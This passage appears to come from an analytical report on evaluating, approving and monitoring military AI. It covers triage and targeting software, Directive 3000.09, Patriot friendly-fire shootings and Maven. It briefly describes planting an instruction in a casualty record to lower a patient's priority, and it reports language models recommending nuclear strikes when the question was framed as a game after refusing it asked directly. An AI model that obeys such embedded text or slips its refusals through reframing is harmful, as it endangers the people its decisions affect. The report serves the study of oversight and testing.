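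ACE also measured whether pilots trusted the software while it flew. Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, had nine pilots manage a mission in live flight while software handled the dogfight. They recorded how often the pilots switched the software off, how often they looked up to check on it, and how hard they were working. Behaviour is harder to fake than answers to a questionnaire. But the researchers could not yet say whether the pilots' trust was appropriate. A pilot who rarely checks on the software may have correctly judged that it is good, or may have stopped paying attention.

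In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested an aid that helps pilots divide their attention between the software and their other tasks. With the aid, pilots did better on those tasks, had a lower workload and trusted the software more. The software only appeared to be flying, so the rise in trust is not evidence that the pilots judged a real system more accurately.

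### How much a clean record proves

A record without failures sounds conclusive, but it depends on the number of trials. If software fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 trials, the failure rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely comes from

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

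After 300 trials without a failure, evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but they can't rule out a rate just under that. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures at that rate in 10,000 decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 | 13% | About 1,330 |
| 300 | 1% | About 100 |
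| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |

A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

ACE made 21 test flights in the period that Kohler describes. Even if every flight had included a dogfight, the record would be compatible with a pilot having to step in on 13% of flights. The engineers also made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during that period, so the flights did not all test the same system. The flights were meant to show that people could test such software safely, so these limits are not a criticism of them, but they are a reason not to quote the record as a reliability figure.

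Repeated runs in a simulator may not be independent trials. Evaluators might run 30 scenarios ten times each and count 300 trials. If the software always does the same thing in the same scenario, they have only 30. With no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is then 9.5% instead of 1%.

Evaluators need to report results on rare cases separately, because an overall score can hide failures on them. If five of 1,000 simulated casualties have an unusual injury, software that gets all five wrong and everything else right still scores 99.5%. Even if it gets all five right, its failure rate on that injury could be as high as 45%. To estimate that rate more precisely, evaluators have to generate several hundred casualties with that injury, however seldom it occurs.

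### Measuring how hard a test is

Three hundred easy trials also prove less than 300 hard ones. DARPA's *ASIMOV* (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) describes a programme to measure difficulty for ethical decisions. One set of benchmarks is meant to measure how ethically difficult a planned use of an autonomous system is. Another is meant to measure how ready a system is for that use, judged by military operational values, which would include what a commander expects of the system.

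Suppose two systems each act acceptably in 90 of 100 scenarios. The first was tested on 90 easy scenarios and 10 hard ones, and failed every hard one. The second was tested on 50 easy and 50 hard ones, and failed 10 of the hard ones. The second system succeeded in 80% of its hard scenarios and the first in none, but without a measure of difficulty, a buyer would see only two identical scores.

How hard a scenario is for a system is difficult to measure. If a scenario counts as hard because systems often fail it, the scale changes whenever the systems improve. Expert disagreement is a more stable measure, but it can reflect unclear facts instead of conflicting duties. DARPA (2024) awarded seven contracts for seven different approaches, which is sensible at this stage, although the results may not be comparable.

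ASIMOV develops benchmarks, not the systems themselves, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted* notes, so its researchers have no product of their own to favor. In *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, Keller compares the planned framework to Technology Readiness Levels, a widely used scale of technological maturity. A single level is easy to put in a contract, but a system could earn a high one by handling civilians carefully even if it ignored attempts to surrender.

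### Language models in war games

Evaluators can check whether software answers a question consistently even when the question has no right answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models this way. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. In those 76, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose from five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, and using them. The researchers varied the state and the wording to make 9,514 prompts in all, and gave each prompt to every model five times with the options in random order.

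The share of escalation answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of escalation prompts.

The models are steady on some prompts and very unsteady on others. If they gave their usual answer 84% of the time on every prompt, all five runs would agree on about 43% of prompts, which matches the result. But at least four of the five would then agree on roughly 82% of prompts, and the actual figure was 67%. A tester who asks each question once can't tell which prompts get steady answers.

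Some of this variation comes from shuffling the options and from a setting that makes answers more random. Developers can turn down the randomness to make a model's answers more consistent, but the model would repeat bad answers as well as good ones, and new wording could still change them.

Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their design whether this is sensible, since states differ in their strategy, or a stereotype from the training data. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike also made three models choose nuclear options more often. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same game in different languages, and some recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.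 It also showed that a refusal in one test is poor evidence that a model will refuse in another. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching nuclear weapons, but all nine played when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

Time pressure changed behaviour even more in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against the other models and GPT-5.2 won none. With a deadline, Claude's win rate fell to 33% and GPT-5.2's rose to 75%. Each model played only 12 games against its rivals, so the percentages are rough, but a reversal this large is hard to attribute to chance alone. An evaluator who tested without deadlines might have picked GPT-5.2 as the more cautious adviser and missed its willingness to use strategic nuclear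 weapons when time was running out. None of the models chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence.

Neither study put human experts through the same decisions, but an earlier one by Lamparth and colleagues did. In 2024, they compared language models with national security experts in a war game between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. Payne says the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Jensen and colleagues more cautiously say the models' responses "can be more aggressive". *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in another 2024 experiment, all five models tested were prone to sudden escalation and none de-escalated over the course of a game.

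Companies have since replaced those models, and the ones that Payne and Jensen tested are ageing too, so the rates are weak evidence of how today's software would behave. The newer work also lacks a human comparison. A model's 23% rate of choosing nuclear options would look ordinary if a panel of trusted officers chose them in 20% of the same scenarios, but alarming if the officers chose them in 2%.

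### Changed conditions, false information and updates

An average score applies only to the mixture of cases in the test. For example, a planning tool might produce plans that work 98% of the time in clear weather and 60% in cloud. It would score 94% in a test where one scenario in ten is cloudy, but the same tool would score 79% in a campaign where half the days are cloudy. Reporting results for clear weather and cloud separately would let a commander estimate this drop before the campaign.

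Conditions can also change mid-task. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a sprint in which the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the simulation. This is a good test because software may keep following the original rules. Henley gives no figures for how well the tools performed after the change.

Averages are even less useful against an enemy, who can choose the conditions. An enemy who learns that the tool performs poorly under cloud will move on cloudy days, so the 60% figure for those days becomes the one that matters. The enemy can also tamper with the software's inputs, for example by forging a message that puts a friendly unit in the wrong place. Language models have an additional weakness because they can mistake text in a report for an instruction. Someone could add a line to a casualty record telling the software to lower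 that person's priority. Random testing is unlikely to reveal such attacks, so evaluators need a separate team that tries to cause failures and reports how much effort each failure took.

Tests with missing information need a slightly different score. Evaluators can take descriptions of casualties whose correct tags are known, delete the pulse from each and count three results: the right tag, a warning that the pulse is missing, and a wrong tag without a warning. One program might get 85% right and 15% wrong. Another might get 70% right, give a warning for 28% and get 2% wrong. The second is better for a medic who can go back and feel for a pulse. With no human in the loop, a warning is useful only if the software also has a safe default, such as treating the casualty as immediate until someone finds out more. Evaluators can test false information similarly, for example by recording no pulse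 for a casualty who is talking.

Finally, a test result applies only to the version tested. Jensen and colleagues compared their eight models in pairs and found significant differences in how they handled escalation in 27 of the 28 pairs, so changing a decision tool's underlying model can change its advice. Even a modest update can change which cases the tool gets wrong. For example, an old version and a new one might each mis-tag 100 of 1,000 casualties, with only 40 casualties mis-tagged by both. Accuracy would stay at 90%, but the new version would mis-tag 60 casualties whom the old one tagged correctly. Evaluators can find these new errors by comparing the two versions' results for each casualty. They should also keep some test cases secret from the developers, who might otherwise tune each update to the test.

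## Approving a system and assigning responsibility

After testing, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough to justify using the system. In the United States, who makes that decision and what they must see first depend mostly on whether the system is a weapon.

### What officials check before fielding a weapon

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest published text of Directive 3000.09, normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that laboratory work and field experiments need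 neither approval.

| Matter | Before development | Before fielding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of judgement over the use of force | Demonstrations show that the system, doctrine and training let them do so |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including possible enemy action | Tests have assessed performance in those conditions and shown that staff can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
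| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in data, use and surroundings |
| AI ethics | Plans exist for following the department's AI principles | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

None of these checks has a pass mark. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's aims. A record of 300 independent trials without a failure supports a failure rate below about 1%, which might satisfy some officials but not others. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive does not set any.

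Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review but still need testing and a legal review. They include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. The semi-autonomous exemption depends on how the department intends to use the weapon. A drone like the Altius, which can complete a mission alone, could therefore avoid senior review if the department fields it only to attack targets that an operator has selected. However, the directive forbids commanders to use such a weapon outside its category without new approval.

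Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the directive for leaving "appropriate levels of human judgment" ambiguous. The vagueness has a purpose, because a missile defence crew with ten seconds can't exercise the same judgement as a patrol with an hour. But a commander who picks an area, a time and a type of target before launch might already have exercised enough judgement to meet the requirement.

Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly officials apply these requirements. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. In 2023, a defence official declined to discuss individual systems. Legislative text in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, would make the department notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and give its reasons, but this would not reveal ordinary approvals.

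### Triage, network defence and other software that isn't a weapon

The directive doesn't cover ITM's triage software or its network-defence agent, so neither needs the senior review. It does cover a target-ranking function built into a weapon, but probably not a separate planning tool that ranks the same targets for a human. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole software "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That would bring targeting tools under review but leave out triage software, even though triage mistakes can also kill people.

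The department's general AI principles, adopted in 2020, still apply. They require AI to have well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses throughout its life. Staff must exercise appropriate judgement, remain responsible, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Software that guides treatment may also count as a medical device, in which case the Food and Drug Administration would have a role.

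The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, adds that all AI adopted for national security must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Steerability means being able to shape a system's behaviour towards given objectives, which is close to what ITM's developers do when they set a target. Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. The memorandum doesn't specify how soon this must happen, so a hospital that reviews its software's decisions every evening could arguably comply, but the review wouldn't help a casualty whom the software ranked too low that morning.

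The same memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires annual reviews after that. The department does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is the best guide to current policy.

### British and NATO rules

Britain's rules apply to AI in general, not only to weapons. Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, applies across the Ministry of Defence, so it would cover a triage tool as well as a drone. JSP 936's standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. Wider British doctrine calls for "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and care, and include the requirement that "clear human responsibility shall apply".

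Triage software with the human off the loop could meet NATO's wording more easily than Britain's, because a hospital commander can accept responsibility in advance for decisions she never sees. That would hardly count as oversight unless she also reviewed the results and could stop the software. A British official might reply that light oversight is appropriate when the alternative is no triage at all, and the published wording doesn't clearly rule that out.

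### ITM's certification model

No existing rule was written for software like ITM's, so DARPA asked the programme's policy team to draft one. The team's certification model was supposed to help decide who would benefit from triage software and when adopting it would be appropriate. It also had to explain how to assess each element. For example, DARPA said that listing "performance" would not be enough without an evaluation process and metrics.

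Entries that meet this requirement might look like the following, in which the thresholds are invented:

| Element | Test | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match to the commander | New probes, answered by the software and again by the commander | The software is as close to the commander's first answers as the commander's second answers are |
| Medical accuracy | 1,000 simulated casualties who need immediate care | The software gives at most five a lower priority |
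| Calibrated trust | Seeded errors during a month of routine training | Medics catch at least 80% |
| Binding rules | Swapped names, units and uniforms | The more urgent casualty comes first every time |

Writing the thresholds down before testing would stop anyone from adjusting them to fit the results. It would also force officials to say openly how many missed casualties they would accept.

DARPA also asked the team to lead a process it calls DevEthOps. In ordinary "DevOps", the people who write software and the people who run it work together in short cycles of release and repair. In DevEthOps, they also check the legal, moral and ethical implications of design choices during those cycles. For instance, if a developer wanted to add an adjustable setting for affiliation focus, the team could ask whether it might break the medical-priority rule and write a test for that before the next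 release. A problem found at that stage is much easier to fix than one found at final approval. DARPA also wants the process to extend the "virtuous intentions" of everyone involved, which would be harder to test.

The draft certification model was due by the end of Phase 2, which the 2022 call's planning dates put at about April 2026. Phase 2 began about six months later than those dates implied, so its planned 18 months would have run to about October 2026. Neither DARPA nor the policy team appears to have published the model or a full account of how DevEthOps worked in practice, though a draft of the model may well exist inside the programme. ITM's public record includes studies of measurement, software and delegation, but no document setting out how much of that evidence an approving official would need.

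### Who answers for a bad decision

In its field hospital example, DARPA expected the senior surgeon to bear responsibility for the software's decisions because of the surgeon's position, authority and training. This is partly reasonable, because the surgeon can decide whether to use the software, for which casualties, and with what target. But with the human off the loop, the surgeon cannot correct individual decisions, and people are usually reluctant to blame someone for what they could not foresee or prevent.

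Under command responsibility in the law of war, commanders can be criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. The doctrine fits triage software badly because a program can't commit a crime and most bad triage decisions aren't crimes. Asking what the commander knew or should have known is still useful.

Suppose a colonel runs a field hospital with software tuned to her own answers. The software keeps the only surgical team with a stable patient, and a new arrival bleeds to death. Who should answer for this depends on what went wrong. The following is a suggestion about fairness, not a statement of existing law:

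| What went wrong | Who should answer first |
| --- | --- |
| The software correctly followed the colonel's preference for finishing with current patients | The colonel, who accepted the target |
| The measurement team had scored her answers wrongly | The measurement team |
| The software misread the new arrival's blood pressure, a weakness its developer knew about but hadn't disclosed | The developer |
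| Officials had waived the test that would have revealed the weakness | The approving officials |
| The colonel was using the software for children, although the approval covered only adults | The colonel |

Investigators could look for the cause by correcting one thing at a time and rerunning the decision. Suppose the software rates "stay with the current patient" at 0.8 for continuing care and "switch" at 0.2, and the colonel's target is 0.7. Staying is 0.1 away from the target and switching is 0.5 away, so the software chooses to stay. If her answers, properly scored, give a target of 0.3, the distances reverse and the software switches, which means the scoring error changed the decision. If the target really was 0.7 and correcting the blood pressure doesn't change the choice either, the decision followed from her own priority. Sometimes either correction alone would have saved the patient,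 and then both teams bear some responsibility.

This exercise is possible only if the software records its version, target, inputs and ratings. Kitware's rating method makes the exercise fairly easy. Pooling a language model's answers makes it harder, because the model may answer differently the next time.

Responsibility is different when the software copies a stranger, as in DARPA's small-unit example, where it imitates a group of respected surgeons who are not present. A surgeon who answered 40 probes honestly two years earlier didn't choose the casualty's treatment and had no power to stop it. Blaming that surgeon would be unfair and would discourage others from taking part. The people who picked the surgeon as a model should answer for that choice, including whether the profile suited the new setting. The surgeon should at least know where the profile will be used and be able to object.

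The medic holding the tablet is in an even weaker position than the colonel. If a commander orders a soldier with little medical training to follow the software, it is fair to expect the soldier to notice that a casualty marked dead is talking, but not to notice a subtle misjudgement about an abdominal wound.

US rules only partly settle who is responsible. The directive requires people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to do so with appropriate care and within the law, but it doesn't cover triage. The AI principles keep "DoD personnel" responsible for developing and using AI, which leaves out a contractor's engineers. NSPM-11 also holds commanders accountable, but the obligations in that passage concern free speech, surveillance and civil liberties.

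Contractors are also protected from some claims over the design of military equipment. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about. "Decide as this surgeon would" is probably not a precise enough specification. If a court found that it was, the software's developer might escape liability for copying the colonel faithfully, but not for hiding the blood pressure problem.

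Unless people agree in advance on who is responsible, each person can shift the blame to another. The colonel relied on the approval, the officials relied on the tests, and the developer built what the contract specified. An approval document could reduce this problem if it named the people responsible for the target, the measurements, the software and the conditions of use, and each of them signed it.

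### Oversight in late 2026

The offices that would check such a document have been understaffed. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) summarises a report on the Pentagon's responsible-AI work, published on 14 October by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan were incomplete as of April. The Responsible AI Working Council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, such as writing guidance for generative AI. The GAO recommended addressing the division's staffing needs and giving the council a formal charter.

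Three people can't give much attention to each system a large department adopts. But these figures don't show that anyone fielded an unsafe system. The services and other offices also test systems, and some of the unfinished efforts may matter little.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to cut its staff by about half, saying its work was redundant. Under Directive 3000.09, this office approves operational test plans for major weapons programmes and sets standards for collecting data after fielding. Its workload is more likely to grow than shrink if the department fields more autonomous weapons.

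The department has meanwhile moved to adopt AI faster. Its January strategy, described in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), calls for adopting the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by statute. The directive's testing rules are department policy, so the board might be able to waive them, although the directive allows only the Deputy Secretary to waive senior review. The department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects.

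In November, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The new name does not change existing AI regulations, and the office's head has promised that its programmes will continue uninterrupted. But Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the office's website now lists only two leaders. Spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven, the department's main AI platform for command and control. Even if the department knows who is accountable, a medic, supplier or member of Congress with a complaint might not.

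Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin operating by October 2027. Its planners want Congress to let it buy equipment under its own authority. If Congress doesn't act, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities", according to a memo obtained by Vincent (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). A command charged with fielding drones quickly will have an incentive to judge its own tests generously, so it matters who checks them.

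### The dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop contract limits on their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The department rejected those limits on 27 February. It also designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the administration told agencies to stop using its products. A federal judge later temporarily blocked both measures (Hoodline, 2026, citing CBS News).

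The government argues that the chain of command, not a company, should decide how to use military tools within the law. Soldiers also can't rely on software that a supplier might withdraw during an operation. NSPM-11 therefore requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

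Anthropic argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) goes further and treats the department's refusal as a sign that it is unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards.

The two sides' strongest points are partly about different things. A commander can plan around a limit written into a contract because it is known in advance, much as pilots plan around an aircraft's maximum altitude. A supplier's power to switch off a system mid-operation is a much greater danger to the people using it. The government could ban that power and still accept contractual limits. It would still have to decide who interprets an unclear limit when a unit is under attack, and on that question its concern about the chain of command is hard to dismiss.

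Triage software falls outside both of Anthropic's limits, but the ban on unapproved changes would affect it. The ban would help evaluators because the model in use would stay the one they tested, but it could also delay an urgent repair. By May, the department had eight AI suppliers for its most highly classified networks instead of one. This makes it less dependent on any single company, but evaluators may have to test models from all eight.

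### How quickly to approve

Supporters of faster approval argue that adversaries won't wait for it. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, who said the task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast ...". The White House blames earlier rules for hampering adoption while competitors deployed their own systems. Delay can also cause deaths, and a casualty who dies because a good triage tool is still under review matters as much as one who dies because of a bad tool.

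Critics reply that approval is worth little without evidence. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth in June about the risks of a rapid rewrite of Directive 3000.09 that shortens testing or limits human judgement, and asked, among other things, how the new version would prevent friendly fire. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers needed to be removed, but argue that operators learn to distrust and bypass a model when nobody has worked out how it fails.

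They also complain that NSPM-11 doesn't make any office responsible for assurance or fund the work. This is only partly fair, because the memorandum gave the Secretary (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard testing methods. But it didn't provide funding, and some of the methods may stay classified.

Whether to wait before approving a system depends on how much people already know about it. Suppose a triage tool would save five lives a month if it is good and cause ten deaths a month if it is bad, and the war will last 24 months. A three-month test would show which it is.

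| Chance that the tool is good | Expected lives saved by fielding now | Expected lives saved by testing first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 12 | 74 |
| 94% | 98 | 99 |
| 99% | 116 | 104 |

Testing first is better unless people are already more than about 94% sure that the tool is good. The numbers are invented, and the comparison leaves out the chance that someone would notice a bad tool in use and withdraw it. If someone would do so within a month, fielding early would be much less risky. But bad triage decisions are hard to notice, because some casualties die however well medics treat them.

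In 30 days, evaluators can run a model through thousands of simulated casualties, but they probably cannot recruit several dozen medics, measure their attributes and find out whether the medics catch the model's mistakes, let alone whether they still do after months of good results. A 30-day rule would therefore tend to remove the evidence about people first, and ITM's case for delegation depends on that evidence more than most such cases do.

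Approval also affects trust directly. The West Point cadets followed an adviser almost twice as often when the researchers described it as extensively tested. Official approval may affect medics the same way, so approving software whose tests were waived could lead them to trust it more than the evidence justifies.

Better testing can sometimes speed up deployment. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes another GAO report, which made 13 recommendations for updating the department's testing policies, partly so that troops could get weapons sooner. When a need is urgent, an approval could have an expiry date and a list of the tests still to do. NSPM-11 already has a similar rule for supplier contracts. An exception that lets an agency keep a contract it should otherwise end can last no more than a year, and the head of the agency must report it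 to the White House within 30 days.

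## Watching how such systems are used in operations

An approval with an expiry date and a list of unfinished tests is useful only if somebody tracks what the system does in the meantime. There appears to be no public record of anyone using ITM's software on real casualties, so the evidence from operations comes mostly from missile defence and targeting.

### What to record

A triage tablet's log should include every recommendation, even those the medic never opened, along with the software's version, target and inputs. It should show whether the medic accepted, changed or rejected each recommendation, how long the medic spent on it, and what happened to the casualty. It should also include near misses, such as when the software marks a living casualty as dead and the medic notices in time.

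The override rate alone doesn't show what share of the software's mistakes reviewers catch. Suppose they review 1,000 recommendations and reject 20, all of which are wrong. The override rate is 2% whether the software made 20 mistakes and the reviewers caught them all, or it made 100 and they missed 80. A separate team could find out which happened by checking a random sample of 200 of the 980 accepted recommendations. It would expect to find no mistakes in the first case and about 16 in the second.

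Outcomes can mislead too. If medics mostly override the software for the most badly hurt casualties, those casualties will die more often than the others, and overriding will look harmful even if it saved lives. The log therefore needs to record how badly hurt each casualty was.

The time available to review each recommendation shrinks quickly as the number of recommendations grows. In a hypothetical example, ten reviewers who each work eight hours a day have 4,800 minutes between them. If a thorough check takes 15 minutes, they can check at most 320 recommendations a day thoroughly.

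| Recommendations per day | Average time for each | Share that could get a thorough check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 48 minutes | 100% |
| 320 | 15 minutes | 100% |
| 1,000 | 4.8 minutes | 32% |
| 5,000 | 58 seconds | 6% |

An average doesn't show how reviewers divide their time. With 1,000 recommendations, they might check 300 thoroughly and spend about 26 seconds on each of the other 700. The log should therefore record the review time for each recommendation. Even that is only an upper limit on how long the reviewer paid attention, since a reviewer can leave a page open while doing something else.

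### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US Army missile-defence system whose software classifies the objects its radar tracks. Early in the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs the first shooting. Late on 22 March, a British Tornado had just begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight towards them. An electronic query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both people on the Tornado.

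The crew had followed their rules of engagement. Several safeguards that might have stopped them had already failed:

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
| --- | --- |
| The software's criteria for a missile | They covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just Iraq's, and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado |
| Encrypted identification signal | The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the aircrew didn't know about |
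| Unencrypted identification signal | Nobody had loaded the codes into the battery's equipment |
| A view of the wider airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| The crew's judgement | Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and did not focus on false alarms |

If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but people who think a missile is seconds away have little reason to wait.

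Better records might have prevented this. The British inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during its mission. A British air-defence unit regularly checked departing aircraft and had logged no fault with this one, but because the unit logged only faults, no one could tell from the log whether it had received a reply from the Tornado or had never checked it. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended testing every aircraft's signal after take-off.

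The second shooting happened on 2 April near Karbala. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified its coordination centre, which also labelled the jet's path as a missile track. Notifying the centre did not prevent the shooting. If the centre relied on the same radar data as the battery, its agreement was only weak evidence that the track was a missile.

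Patriot's record looks much worse when one counts mistaken shootings per engagement rather than per sortie. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, compared nine enemy ballistic missiles with about 41,000 coalition sorties. Two mistaken shootings in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000. But US Patriot units fired in only 11 engagements, and *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) points out that 18% of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. Neither figure includes the near misses, when the software labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile and the crew held fire, which could have revealed the problem before anyone died.

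Hawley, an Army researcher, found that operational tests had already shown the software misclassifying aircraft, but this information never reached crew training. He traces the operators' excessive trust to years of decisions by designers, trainers and commanders, and warns against blaming the crews too much. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had also encouraged people to trust it.

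The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, with new displays, software and training. It still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because the batteries engaged all nine missiles and none caused damage or deaths. It also reported that investigators often had too little data to identify the exact causes of the mistaken shootings.

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and speed were probably enough on their own to cause the Tornado shooting, although other safeguards might have prevented it. That seems to overstate the role of automation, because if a working identification signal would have saved the Tornado, several things had to go wrong together. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, attributes the two shootings to a mix of human and machine failures, which fits the inquiries better.

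After the F/A-18 was lost, commanders barred crews from using Patriot's fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16*. The ban was sensible, but it would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew that shot it down launched the missile themselves. A similar mistake happened in December 2024, when a US Navy ship shot down an American F/A-18 after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both crew members ejected safely.

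### Maven in Operation Epic Fury

Operation Epic Fury is the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps staff find and rank targets. Kane and Chaudhry report that the command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They report 13,000 strikes in total over 38 days, or about 340 a day. Just Security reports that the first day's total was ten times the number of targets staff could process before Maven. Unless the number of reviewers also rose tenfold, each target probably received less human attention.

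The military's account is mostly about speed and scale. In May, the Pentagon's chief AI officer told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He also says in the statement that the time needed to synchronise targeting fell from weeks to hours. These figures probably cover different steps, and neither shows how long a person spent checking a target.

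Stanley's best argument is about fatigue. Before Maven, intelligence analysts typically spent 16-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. Exhausted people miss things, so a slower process with more human work isn't necessarily safer. But he also told Congress that the question was no longer "whether it works", citing the numbers of strikes and users. He gave no figures for how often recommendations were wrong or how often people rejected them.

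More accurate software can still lead to more mistakes if it produces more targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff approve 100 targets a day without the software and get 1% wrong, but approve 1,000 a day with it and get 0.5% wrong. The error rate halves, but mistaken strikes rise from one a day to five.

Officials describe Maven as decision support. Representative Rob Wittman told NOTUS that he was confident a human was in the loop during strikes, and that programs like Maven help gather information for decisions (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*). That is probably true, but having a human in the loop does not always prevent mistakes, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in the loop too.

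### The Minab school strike

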